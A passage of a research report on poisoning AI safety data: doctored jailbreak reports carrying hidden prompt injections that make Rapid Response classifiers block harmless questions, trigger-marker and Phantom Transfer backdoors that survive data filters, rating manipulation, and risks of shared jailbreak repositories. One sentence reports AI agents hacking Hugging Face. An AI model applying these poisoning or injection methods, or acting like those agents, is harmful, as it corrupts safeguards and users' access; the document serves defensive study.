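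That doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, who planted a specific behaviour and left the model otherwise normal. Halder and colleagues measured overall quality without planting any particular behaviour, and used higher poisoning rates than most studies of attacks.

Adding clean data can make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but every prompt included a particular marker. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, whose prompts lacked the marker, answered in German 72% of the time when the marker was present and never when it was absent.

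They argue that the poisoned lists alone don't teach the model to connect German with the marker, because every example has both the marker and the same kind of task. The ordinary lists have the same kind of task without the marker, so the model can learn which feature matters. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% when three in ten were poisoned, and vanished when all of them were. Adding unrelated data weakened the effect.

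In a related experiment, the team trained a model on examples of cheating at small tasks, with instructions that asked for cheating. Adding normal answers with ordinary instructions to the training data raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned replies under the cheating instructions from 6.7% to 15.7%.

None of these experiments involved ratings, and the effect depends on a marker that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones. An attacker's odd prompts could conceivably act as that marker, but then the model would give the false answers mainly to odd prompts, which wouldn't help an attacker who wants to reach ordinary users. The finding is more of a problem for developers who test a suspicious batch of feedback by training on it separately. The batch could look harmless alone and still do damage once they mix it with everyone else's feedback.

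### Earlier attacks and the question of refusals

Before *LLM Hypnosis*, researchers mostly studied attackers with more control over preference data. Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a backdoor by poisoning the comparisons that teach a reward model what people prefer. The attack RankPoison, published the same year, reversed selected comparisons to make a model write longer answers. PoisonBench (2024) compared many attacks on DPO and other preference-tuning methods. Hillel and colleagues point out that attackers in such studies typically control both the prompt and the answer. These attackers resemble a dishonest contractor or the publisher of a dataset more than someone using a chatbot.

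*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses a more limited attacker, who can reverse labels in an existing set of comparisons but can't add new text. This attacker can still change other people's judgements, which a user with a thumbs-up button can't do.

None of these studies used ordinary ratings to weaken a model's refusals. *LLM Hypnosis* tested false facts, fake news and insecure code. To attack refusals this way, a user would first have to get a harmful answer out of the model, probably with a jailbreak, and then approve it. A safety classifier might block the answer, or the developer might filter the conversation out of the training data. If the examples got through, the fine-tuning results from Souly and colleagues suggest that a lot of clean data might not neutralise them. But that experiment trained the model to imitate harmful answers directly, which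 is a stronger form of training than a thumbs-up.

An attacker could also give refusals low ratings, which requires no jailbreak. The best evidence comes from Han and colleagues, whose model for predicting hearts sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals because people seldom react warmly to being refused. Using a safety classifier to remove such examples helped only slightly, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Both versions trained on predicted hearts still scored somewhat worse on safety than the baseline.

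That decline came from the reactions of ordinary users. False ratings against refusals would also tend to lower the safety score, and a developer would find them hard to tell apart from the complaints of sincerely annoyed users. The further drop a campaign could cause would depend largely on the weight of the safety reward, which isn't trained on users' heart reactions.

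## Can submitted jailbreaks corrupt the classifiers trained on them?

A false rating is usually outnumbered by honest ones, but a report of a new kind of jailbreak may be one of only a handful, and some developers generate more examples from each report before training a classifier on them. *Rapid Poison*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, showed that 18 doctored reports out of 900 could make a classifier block nearly every harmless question about law.

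### Multiplying a jailbreak

The method they attacked, Rapid Response, is the basis for Anthropic's retraining on variants of reported jailbreaks. When a developer catches a jailbreak that got past its classifier, a second language model summarises the jailbreak's strategy and writes new versions aimed at different harmful requests, making about 1,000 attempts for each strategy. The developer then trains the classifier to tell these variants apart from ordinary conversations. Finally, the developer adjusts the classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a message, so that it refuses harmless messages about as often as before.

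*Rapid Response* tested this in 2024 with six published jailbreak strategies and three models, including GPT-4o. After the classifier had learned from one example of each strategy, the success rate fell more than 240-fold for similar attacks and more than 15-fold for altered attacks it hadn't seen. Much of the benefit came from the variants. When the team repeated the original jailbreaks to fill a training set of the same size, about 12% of attacks still worked, compared with 1.3% when it used the variants.

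The paper also warned that people who knew how the method worked might design attacks to exploit it.

### How Anthropic uses reports

Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had been testing an earlier set of classifiers. It divided the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, according to Anthropic's safeguards report. This test is more realistic than the original because the later prompts came from people who were still looking for new ways to get past the classifiers. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though releasing it could take days.

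Even when the reports were honest, training on them raised false positives on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding more harmless biology to the training data would probably fix this.

According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company trains on the jailbreak attempts of approved participants in its bounty programme, who sign a non-disclosure agreement and try to get answers to eight harmful questions about biology. More than 100 of them are active in an average month, and the top payment has risen to $45,000. Anthropic has put less emphasis on searching past traffic for jailbreaks because it didn't find the results useful enough, so outside reports presumably matter more than they did. The company also took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that outsiders found.

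Government testers are easier to trust than some other contributors. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a system that such testers built to refine weak jailbreaks into stronger ones. The system produced a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request, and Anthropic is using that jailbreak to improve its safeguards.

But a trustworthy report can also make a classifier worse for ordinary users. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Anthropic's Fable 5 model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique only gave access to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Even so, the classifier that now blocks the technique flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained this classifier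 on synthetic variants.

Anthropic has since invited security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It is also drafting a scale to rank them by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. The company plans to start work on the most severe cases as soon as it has confirmed them, which would leave staff the least time to check those reports for poison.

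### Eighteen doctored reports

The *Rapid Poison* team, whose lead author has posts at both Princeton and Anthropic, built its own version of the Rapid Response pipeline. The classifier was Llama Guard 4, Meta's open 12-billion-parameter model. Google's Gemini models wrote the variants because GPT and Claude models refused.

Like the worm's author in *Paragraph*, the attacker in these experiments controls only samples. The attacker can change some of the submitted jailbreaks but not the harmless training data or any labels. The developer will accept a doctored submission only if it still looks like a harmful request with the same aim as the original. The attacker uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in the submission for the model that writes the variants. If the instructions work, that model produces harmless text of the attacker's choosing, and the pipeline labels it unsafe because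 it came from a reported jailbreak.

The team started with 900 jailbreaks, 300 from each of three published methods. Gemini turned them into 3,000 training examples, about 3.3 per jailbreak, and the team added 3,000 harmless conversations. Eighteen doctored submissions would therefore be expected to produce 18 × 3,000/900 = 60 poisoned examples, or 1% of the 6,000. The real rate was somewhat lower because the hidden instructions didn't always work.

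According to the paper, one crafted input "expands into hundreds of poisoned training examples", far more than the three or four in this experiment. But hundreds would be realistic for a new kind of jailbreak, because the original method generates the same number of variants for each strategy, however many reports the developer has. Suppose a developer has only five reports of a new strategy, one of them doctored, and generates 1,000 variants from them. The doctored report would account for about 200 variants, or 3.3% of a 6,000-item training set. A fixed quota for each strategy therefore gives the most influence to whoever reports the rarest attacks.

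### What the poisoned classifier blocked

The table shows how often the poisoned classifier blocked harmless messages. The exam questions came from MMLU, a standard test covering many subjects. When retrained without poison, the classifier blocked almost none of the exam questions and between 0.8% and 3.2% of general user queries.

| What the attacker targeted | Poisoning rate | Harmless target messages blocked | Other harmless messages blocked |
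|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 1% | 100% | Up to 23% in other formats |
| Questions in JSON, a data format | 1% | 100% | Up to 8% in other formats |
| Plain-text questions | 1% | 91% | Up to 2% in other formats |
| Professional law | 1% | 98% | 8–28% in international law, 0–10% in unrelated subjects |
| Average of five subjects | 1% | 78% | 5% in other subjects |
| Questions that mention ChatGPT | 1% | 98% | 19% of questions that mention Claude |
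| General user queries | 5% | 39–50% | – |

The attack worked better on some subjects than others. It blocked only 47% of questions on high-school biology. An attack on econometrics spread to related subjects such as machine learning. The paper's introduction gives a figure of up to 88% for general queries at a poisoning rate of 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the detailed results, which show 39% to 50% at a rate of 5%.

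The team also made the classifier miss harmful requests at a poisoning rate of 1%.

A developer would quickly notice the attack on general queries, because no company would knowingly release a classifier that refused 39% of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers that refuses 0.05% of real traffic. The previous version refused 0.38%, and that rate, together with the computing power it needed, limited its use.

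The broad attack could still do harm through the last step of Rapid Response, where the developer adjusts the threshold to restore the old refusal rate. If the classifier has learned to give ordinary messages high scores, the developer would have to raise the threshold a long way, and the classifier would then miss more real jailbreaks.

The narrow attacks are harder to spot. Suppose a subject comes up in one in 10,000 messages. Blocking 98% of those messages would make the chatbot useless for that subject but raise the overall refusal rate only from 0.05% to about 0.06%.

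Testing would reveal the problem only if the tests included the kinds of questions the classifier had wrongly learned to block. The multiple-choice attack also made the classifier block every question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the attacker hadn't used. Anthropic's biology test comes from the same set, so in its usual multiple-choice form it would probably expose that attack. It wouldn't show that the classifier had begun to block questions about law. Honest retraining had already changed Anthropic's score on the biology test by almost four percentage points, so staff might also mistake a modest increase caused by poison for a normal side effect.

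Deliberately cautious classifiers can also make poisoning harder to notice. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", so a programmer whose request is blocked has little reason to suspect poisoning. But Anthropic sends the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so each false positive disrupts the user's work less than an outright refusal.

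### How close this is to a real attack

Almost all of the effect depends on the attacker taking control of the model that writes the variants. When the researchers altered jailbreaks but hid no instructions in them, for instance by adding a product's name, the classifier blocked only 6% to 9.5% of harmless questions about that product, compared with 95% or more in the full attack. A developer who could reliably stop prompt injection would prevent most of the false positives.

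The experiment was also easier for the attacker than Anthropic's bounty programme would be. The team checked the doctored submissions by asking a language model whether each one was harmful and kept the original aim. The model judged 97% of them harmful, compared with 90% of the untouched originals. But to earn a bounty, a participant has to get an informative answer past the live classifiers. That took the few people who fully beat Anthropic's public challenge about 50 hours each. Someone who could get 18 such answers would already have little trouble getting past the safeguard.

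An attacker may not need a successful jailbreak, though, because Anthropic says it can train on participants' "jailbreak efforts", which could include failed attempts. Developers also collect jailbreaks from forums and shared repositories, where nobody has approved the contributors.

The false-positive tests used one classifier, one family of variant-writing models and a training set of 6,000 items. A company's classifier probably trains on far more data, but that might not help if the data included few harmless examples of the targeted subject. The attack on general queries still succeeded even though the classifier trained on 3,000 harmless conversations from the same collection as the poison.

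Before publishing, the researchers told the organisations they thought might be directly affected and received approval to release the work.

### Screening the reports and hardening the writer

The first defence in *Rapid Poison* uses another language model to check each submission for hidden instructions before any variants are written. The team tested it on 300 clean jailbreaks and on 18 doctored ones for each of seven types of attack. It missed 10.3% of the doctored submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need to send about 175 doctored submissions to get 18 through, which would be much more conspicuous. But the screen missed 24.1% of the doctored submissions in the attack on coding prompts, and at that rate about 75 would be enough.

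Cleaning the flagged submissions worked badly. The screening model deleted everything in 35% of cases and left traces of the hidden instructions in 56%. Discarding flagged submissions would be safer, but would lose a few honest reports.

The second defence replaces the variant-writing model with Meta SecAlign, a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama that Meta trained to ignore injected instructions. In the attack targeting professional law, this cut the share of harmless questions blocked from 98% to 0%.

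The result is impressive for a single attack, but the hidden instructions were fixed and written by hand. The researchers note that others have already broken SecAlign and several detection systems with attacks designed against them. They consider their attacks a lower limit on what a capable attacker could do, and expect automated methods to find instructions that can hijack any model that writes variants.

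A developer could also check the variants themselves. The paper suggests filtering them for harmfulness but warns that a strict filter might remove unusual attacks, which the classifier most needs to learn. The team's own judge failed to recognise 10% of the untouched jailbreaks as harmful, which gives a rough idea of how many useful examples a filter might remove. Filtering would probably still be worthwhile against the false-positive attacks, because the poisoned examples are ordinary exam questions and chat messages, which a judge should easily reject. The developer can also generate more variants to replace any that are lost.

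### Does a fast defence have to be a fragile one?

*Rapid Poison* concludes that rapid response systems "cannot simultaneously achieve" fast adaptation to new threats, strong generalisation and robustness to manipulated training data. Generalisation here means that the classifier applies what it has learned to new messages and remains useful on harmless ones. The paper bases this conclusion on experiments and doesn't prove it, whereas Venkataraman and colleagues derived limits on worm detectors mathematically.

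Part of the claim is convincing. If a classifier can learn to recognise a whole family of attacks from one report, it can also learn a lot from one bad report. Developers want classifiers that learn this quickly, and it's hard to see how they could avoid some of the risk unless they can tell which reports are bad.

The argument against responding quickly is weaker. Anthropic could train a new classifier in under an hour but sometimes needed days to release it. A language model could screen 900 reports and check 3,000 variants in a fraction of that time, and human reviewers could read five reports of a new jailbreak in an afternoon. These checks would add a little time, but nothing in the experiments suggests that they would have to cause a long delay.

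The SecAlign result also counts against a strict three-way trade-off. The hardened model stopped the attack on law questions without adding a step to the pipeline, and it may not be much worse at writing jailbreak variants. The variants in the original *Rapid Response* experiments came mainly from a Llama model of the same size, and using the most capable model tested there instead of the weakest reduced attack success by only about 40%. If an attacker eventually defeats SecAlign, it will be because nobody has solved prompt injection, a problem that affects slow pipelines as well as fast ones.

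The trade-off seems real but adjustable. A developer can get more robustness by checking more, but the resulting delay matters most when a dangerous jailbreak is already circulating.

### Damage without an attacker

Retraining can ruin a safety classifier even when all the data is harmless. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) retrained three open classifiers on 2,000 ordinary instruction-and-answer examples, as a company might when adapting a model to its own field. They then gave each classifier 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for words that signal a refusal.

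IBM's Granite Guardian went from refusing 85% of the prompts to refusing none. WildGuard, another open classifier, fell from 35% to 5%. Meta's LlamaGuard-3 was less affected, though its internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts became less distinct. There were only 20 prompts, so WildGuard's drop was from seven refusals to one.

Hossain and colleagues attribute Granite Guardian's collapse to specialisation. A classifier built for one job may store the difference between harmful and harmless text in a few features, which new training can easily overwrite. A simpler explanation may be that the model largely lost the ability to give the right kind of output. The examples trained the models to answer instructions rather than classify them, and none of Granite Guardian's answers afterwards either refused or helped. Either way, it would be useless as a safeguard, but the failure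 would be obvious the first time anyone tested it.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the retraining. Before training, they identify the directions in the model's internal activity that best separate a set of known harmful prompts from a set of harmless ones. The model then minimises

task loss + λ × safety penalty

where the penalty grows as the model's internal response to those known prompts shifts along those directions. The weight λ adapts during training. Every 20 steps, the method measures how far the two goals agree, as a number s between −1 (they conflict) and 1 (they agree), and moves λ gradually toward λ(1 − s/2). The penalty therefore gets stronger when learning the new task would damage the old distinction. With it, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts after retraining.

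Rapid Response is less exposed to this kind of accident because it trains the classifier on the task it will perform, with both harmful and harmless examples. In the *Rapid Poison* experiments, retraining on clean data left false positives close to zero on exam questions, so the poison caused nearly all of the blocking. Hossain's penalty probably wouldn't have prevented that blocking, because the set of known prompts included only 20 different harmless questions, and a classifier can keep treating those correctly while it learns to block everything about law.

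## Can poison spread through safety data shared between organizations?

A company that trains on a doctored jailbreak report damages its own classifier, and if it shares the report with competitors, they may damage theirs too. The largest AI developers have been exchanging this kind of material since 2025, and many other developers train and test on the same few public datasets.

### What the companies exchange

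The Frontier Model Forum runs the main exchange. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. It covers flaws such as jailbreaks, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Only member firms could take part at that stage, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

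The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 the members had exchanged "jailbreak repositories" as well as individual warnings. The Forum had also used the shared information to develop test datasets for biology and cybersecurity questions with both harmless and harmful uses. It didn't give the size of the repositories or say which companies had trained on them.

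Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, including generating synthetic data for fine-tuning, strengthening safeguards against known attacks, improving monitoring systems, and designing evaluations. A company could therefore train a classifier and test it on the same shared collection, and the test would then miss any errors in the collection.

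The same document discusses legal protection, trust between members and the risk of overwhelming people with "low-value noise". It doesn't describe any check on whether submissions are accurate, though the Forum's confidential sharing protocols may include one.

The exchange is likely to grow. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and is exploring what it could share with governments. It also wants to host and distribute safety tools for the wider industry. In November 2026 it proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks, similar to the one security teams use for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). In Anthropic's earlier draft of such a scale, staff can raise a jailbreak's calculated score but can't lower it. If a common scale kept that rule, the others could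 rush into retraining too after one company gives a high rating.

Three of the members have also begun working together more closely. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September 2026 that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). He saw no need for an antitrust waiver, but two senators have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data.

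Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists the body's reported aims as setting standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. None of these aims is to exchange data, but common testing standards could lead companies to rely on the same tests.

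### Public datasets and their mistakes

Anyone can download a public safety dataset, and developers mostly use a few of them. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but developers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models by March 2024. The Stanford team then ran five benchmarks on 24 models to make the results easier to compare.

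That approach is still common. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a safety index that combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a jailbreak benchmark and invites contributors to submit attacks for it. When MLCommons tested 39 models, every one scored worse under attack than in ordinary safety tests. A shared test makes such comparisons possible, but a bad test item then affects every developer's score.

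Public datasets contain many mistakes even when no one has attacked them. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2023), Zhu, Wang, Cheng and Liu report finding and fixing errors in an average of 6.16% of labels across 11 datasets drawn from well-known collections, including Jigsaw's online comments and conversations published by Anthropic. Their method compares each label with the labels of similar text, so the figure is an estimate, and people could reasonably disagree about some of the corrections.

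Judgements about which of two answers is better are even less consistent. Bai and colleagues built Anthropic's public collection of such comparisons, and reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that the company's researchers agreed with the paid workers only about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

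These mistakes could hide an attack. A dataset of 10,000 examples with a 6% error rate has about 600 wrong labels, and someone who found 700 might not suspect that an attacker had supplied the extra 100. But the attacker's labels could do much more damage than honest errors, because an attacker can put all 100 on one subject, while honest errors are usually spread over many subjects, where correct examples outnumber them.

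Comparing each text's label with the labels of similar texts may also miss a concentrated attack, since a defence based on the same idea failed in the AndroVenom experiments on Android malware detectors.

### Suppliers that work for several laboratories

Developers also buy data and testing from the same companies. Scale AI, which hires people to write and label training data, has worked for Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. In June 2025 Reuters reported that Google planned to stop using Scale after Meta agreed to buy 49% of it. Google was concerned that a rival might learn about its research, not that anyone would falsify its data. Still, a supplier could send the same bad work to several customers if it reused material or assigned the same dishonest workers to different projects.

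Safety testing is similarly concentrated. The security company Gray Swan has measured how well 54 models resist attempts to get help with chemical weapons, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The company gets its attacks from public competitions and keeps its benchmark items private so that developers can't train on them, but the people who wrote the attacks still know what they submitted.

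OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete ways for outsiders to report a jailbreak, according to Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. If the other four members of the Forum want jailbreaks discovered by the public, they may well be getting some of them second-hand from those two companies.

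### How bad data could get into the pool

A member could share poisoned data deliberately or by accident. For example, someone could send OpenAI or Anthropic a jailbreak report with hidden instructions for the model that writes variants, as in *Rapid Poison*. The report looks like a real attack, so the company adds it to a repository and shares it. Each recipient then asks its own model to write variants. The instructions may fail on some of those models, but a single report could give the attacker up to six chances.

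Pooling can also help by diluting the poison. Suppose one company has five reports of a new jailbreak, one of them doctored, and five other companies have five genuine reports each. If all six combine their reports, the doctored share falls from 20% to about 3% for the first company, but rises from zero to about 3% for the others.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the attack. A small share of poison limits the damage only if the damage depends on the share, and with the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, it depended on the number of poisoned examples instead. If nobody else has seen the new jailbreak, the other companies receive the first company's five reports with no other reports to dilute them.

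An attacker who compromises a supplier can bypass the reporting system, and may control the text, the labels and the notes on where the data came from. A recipient who checks a sample will probably find it consistent, because the attacker wrote all of it.

An attacker can also change a dataset after someone has reviewed it, as *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated. The publishers of some large image collections distribute lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. If the owner of one of those addresses lets the domain name expire, an attacker can buy it and serve a different image to everyone who downloads the collection later. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two such collections, which is around 40,000 images in the smaller one, with its total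 of about 400 million.

Publishers can prevent this by listing a cryptographic hash of each image, which is a short code calculated from the file. The hash changes if the file does, so a downloader can reject any image whose hash doesn't match. However, this also rejects images that have changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing them.

Most text datasets for safety research are complete files, so expired domains matter less. An attacker would instead need to take over a maintainer's account or break into the site that hosts the files. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, which hosts many public datasets. A hash helps here too, if the company gets it from somewhere the attacker can't change. But it proves only that the file is the one someone reviewed,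 so it doesn't help if the reviewer missed the poison.

### A dataset that filters couldn't clean

Reviewers may miss poison even when they know what the attacker did. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who supplies a training dataset that appears to teach a model only to give short answers.

The researchers told one model, the teacher, to favour a particular subject (the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin) while briefly answering general questions from Alpaca, a public dataset with about 52,000 examples. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns referring to the subject. Another model rated each remaining answer three times for signs of favouritism, and the researchers discarded any answer that this model suspected even once.

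Training a second model, the student, on the remaining data made it favour the same subject. The team asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite thing of the relevant kind and counted how often it named that subject. Students trained on clean short answers almost never named it.

Earlier research on "subliminal learning" showed that a model can pick up another model's preferences from unrelated text, even lists of numbers, but the transfer largely failed when the two models came from different families. Phantom Transfer worked across families, for instance from Google's Gemma-3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The main tests used four student models, and the team later tried three more with 20,000 examples each. The effect's strength was hard to predict. Qwen3 named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%, while Gemma-4 named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%.

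The table shows how often two of the students named the target after the researchers tried to clean the data. "Informed judge" is a language model that received a full description of the attack, including its target, and removed suspicious examples. "Rewriting" means another model paraphrased every answer. The comparison column shows the result of deleting 10% of examples at random.

| Student | Target | Random deletion | Informed judge | Rewriting |
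|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Rewriting lowered the average rate at which GPT-4.1 Mini showed the planted preference from 60% to about 33%, and lowered GPT-4.1's from 57% to 39%. These reductions are substantial, though Draganov and colleagues call even the best ones "marginal". Still, a company would hardly accept a model that showed the planted preference a third of the time. Each test had only 50 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

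The paper's 11 defences include the random deletion, so the attack survived ten others. The test most favourable to the defender used a classifier trained on known poison for the same four targets, which no real company would have. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 Mini but failed to stop the other three attacks.

Against Phantom Transfer, the word-frequency filters and judges removed at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and they flagged clean data at similar rates. Poor filter design alone doesn't explain this, because the informed judge caught every poisoned example in several older kinds of attack.

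However, every example in the main datasets was poisoned, so any examples left after filtering were poisoned too. This matters because the strength of the attack depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. In a separate test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had about as much effect as 4,000 among 10,000. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted did not depend on the poisoned share in this way. Here, the clean short answers resemble the poisoned ones and probably pull the student back toward normal behaviour.

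Phantom Transfer is therefore a bigger threat from a supplier of whole datasets than from one contributor to a large pool. If six companies contributed equally and one were compromised, the poisoned share would be about 17%. Filtering wouldn't reduce it much, since the filters can't distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones, but removing everything from the compromised company would. To do that, the other companies would have to know which company each example came from.

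The effect also depended on the kind of question. Training on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended questions made the student name the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended ones. A teacher model's preference can presumably influence long synthetic conversations much more than formulaic refusals, and synthetic training data is one of the uses the Forum permits.

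The experiment changed models' stated preferences. It didn't weaken refusals or make a safety classifier miss anything, and the method may not work as well for those purposes. The examples looked harmless to the researchers, but they didn't test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern in the data.

Checking the trained model worked better than checking the data, at least against the simple version of the attack. When the researchers asked models directly about their preferences, a second model judging the answers flagged every evaluation of a poisoned model, but also 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned one. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another at length, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Writing the start of a model's answer and letting the model continue gave mixed results.

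The team then made a backdoored version, in which the preference appeared only when a question touched on another chosen subject. Half of its 50,000 training examples were clean. Neither the informed judge nor rewriting removed the effect, and direct questions were much less likely to reveal it.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Sharing data is more dangerous if the recipients also share their methods of checking it. Suppose six firms receive the same bad item, and each firm's check catches 90% of bad data. The average number of firms that accept the item is 0.6 whether or not the checks are independent, but the pattern of failures is very different:

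| Outcome for one bad item | Six independent checks | One shared check |
|---|---|---|
| At least one firm accepts it | 47% | 10% |
| All six firms accept it | 0.0001% | 10% |

With independent checks, the chance that all six catch the item is 0.9⁶, or 53%, which leaves a 47% chance that at least one accepts it. The chance that all six miss it is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With a shared check, all six get the same result, so they all catch the item or all miss it.

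The shared check looks better when measured by how often anything goes wrong. But when it fails, no firm has an unaffected classifier to compare with its own, and users who switch to a competitor encounter the same fault. If only one of the six firms' classifiers began blocking questions about law, someone would probably notice.

A miss rate of 10% is plausible, since the model that screened jailbreak reports in *Rapid Poison* missed 10.3% of the doctored ones. If all six firms used that model with the same instructions, they would tend to miss the same reports.

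Real checks are likely to be partly independent. If the six firms reached the same verdict on half of all bad items and independent verdicts on the rest, all six would accept about 5% of bad items. That is half the risk of a fully shared check but 50,000 times the risk of independent ones, so a modest overlap in methods removes most of the protection. Antivirus engines that copied each other's verdicts had the same problem.

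Independent checks help less against an attacker who keeps trying. Getting one item past a shared check would take ten attempts on average. With independent checks, different items can fool different firms, so getting at least one bad item into every firm would take about 24 attempts on average. By then the firms would have rejected the attacker's items well over a hundred times in total, which should give them plenty of warning if they tell one another what they reject.

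They could go further and discard anything that any member rejects. A bad item would then have to pass all six checks, but the group would also lose more honest reports. The screening model in *Rapid Poison* wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean jailbreaks. Six independent checks with that error rate would discard about 21% of the honest reports, possibly including the only examples of a new attack.

### How much a closed membership helps

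The Forum is much harder to join than VirusTotal or an app store, so an attacker can't open 50 accounts and pose as 50 AI companies. Its members have signed an agreement, know each other's researchers, and would damage their own reputations by sending false data. Confidentiality also helps. An attacker could upload a file to VirusTotal and see which engines flagged it, but an outsider can't see how the Forum's members judged a submission and would have to infer it by testing their public models.

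But even in a group with closed membership, a trusted company can share data written by someone untrustworthy. Jailbreak repositories are valuable because they contain attacks by outsiders, some of whom are hostile. The antivirus vendors that passed doctored files to one another in 2013 were also established companies, but the files came from an anonymous source.

Admitting more companies would bring in more honest reports but also give attackers more places to break in. If, for illustration, each member had a 2% chance of a serious compromise in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 11% for six members and 33% for twenty. New members may also be smaller firms with less money for security.

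However, companies kept out of the exchange have to rely more on public datasets, which are easier to poison. Exclusion has also drawn criticism over who gets to write the rules. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

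Nobody has publicly documented a case of poisoning in the Forum's exchange, but the exchange is confidential, and a member that discovered bad data would have little reason to announce it publicly. Data poisoning is among the threats the agreement covers, so the member could at least warn the other five.

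## Can false reports and votes mislead the people who oversee AI?

Bad data in the Forum's exchange of jailbreaks does most of its damage when a company trains on it, but people also use votes and reports from outsiders directly to judge AI systems.

### How a leaderboard counts votes

The best-known public ranking of chatbots comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Every major laboratory uses the leaderboard, and the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

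The ranking measures which answers people prefer, not whether a model is safe. It probably still affects oversight a little, because it influences which models people think are the most capable and therefore need the closest attention.

Arena gives each model a score, s, using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that model A beats model B with probability

e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

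and finds the scores that best fit all the votes. Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time. Since Arena fits all the scores together, a vote between B and C can change A's rank. If B is just above A and loses to C, B's score falls and A may overtake it.

### How many votes it takes

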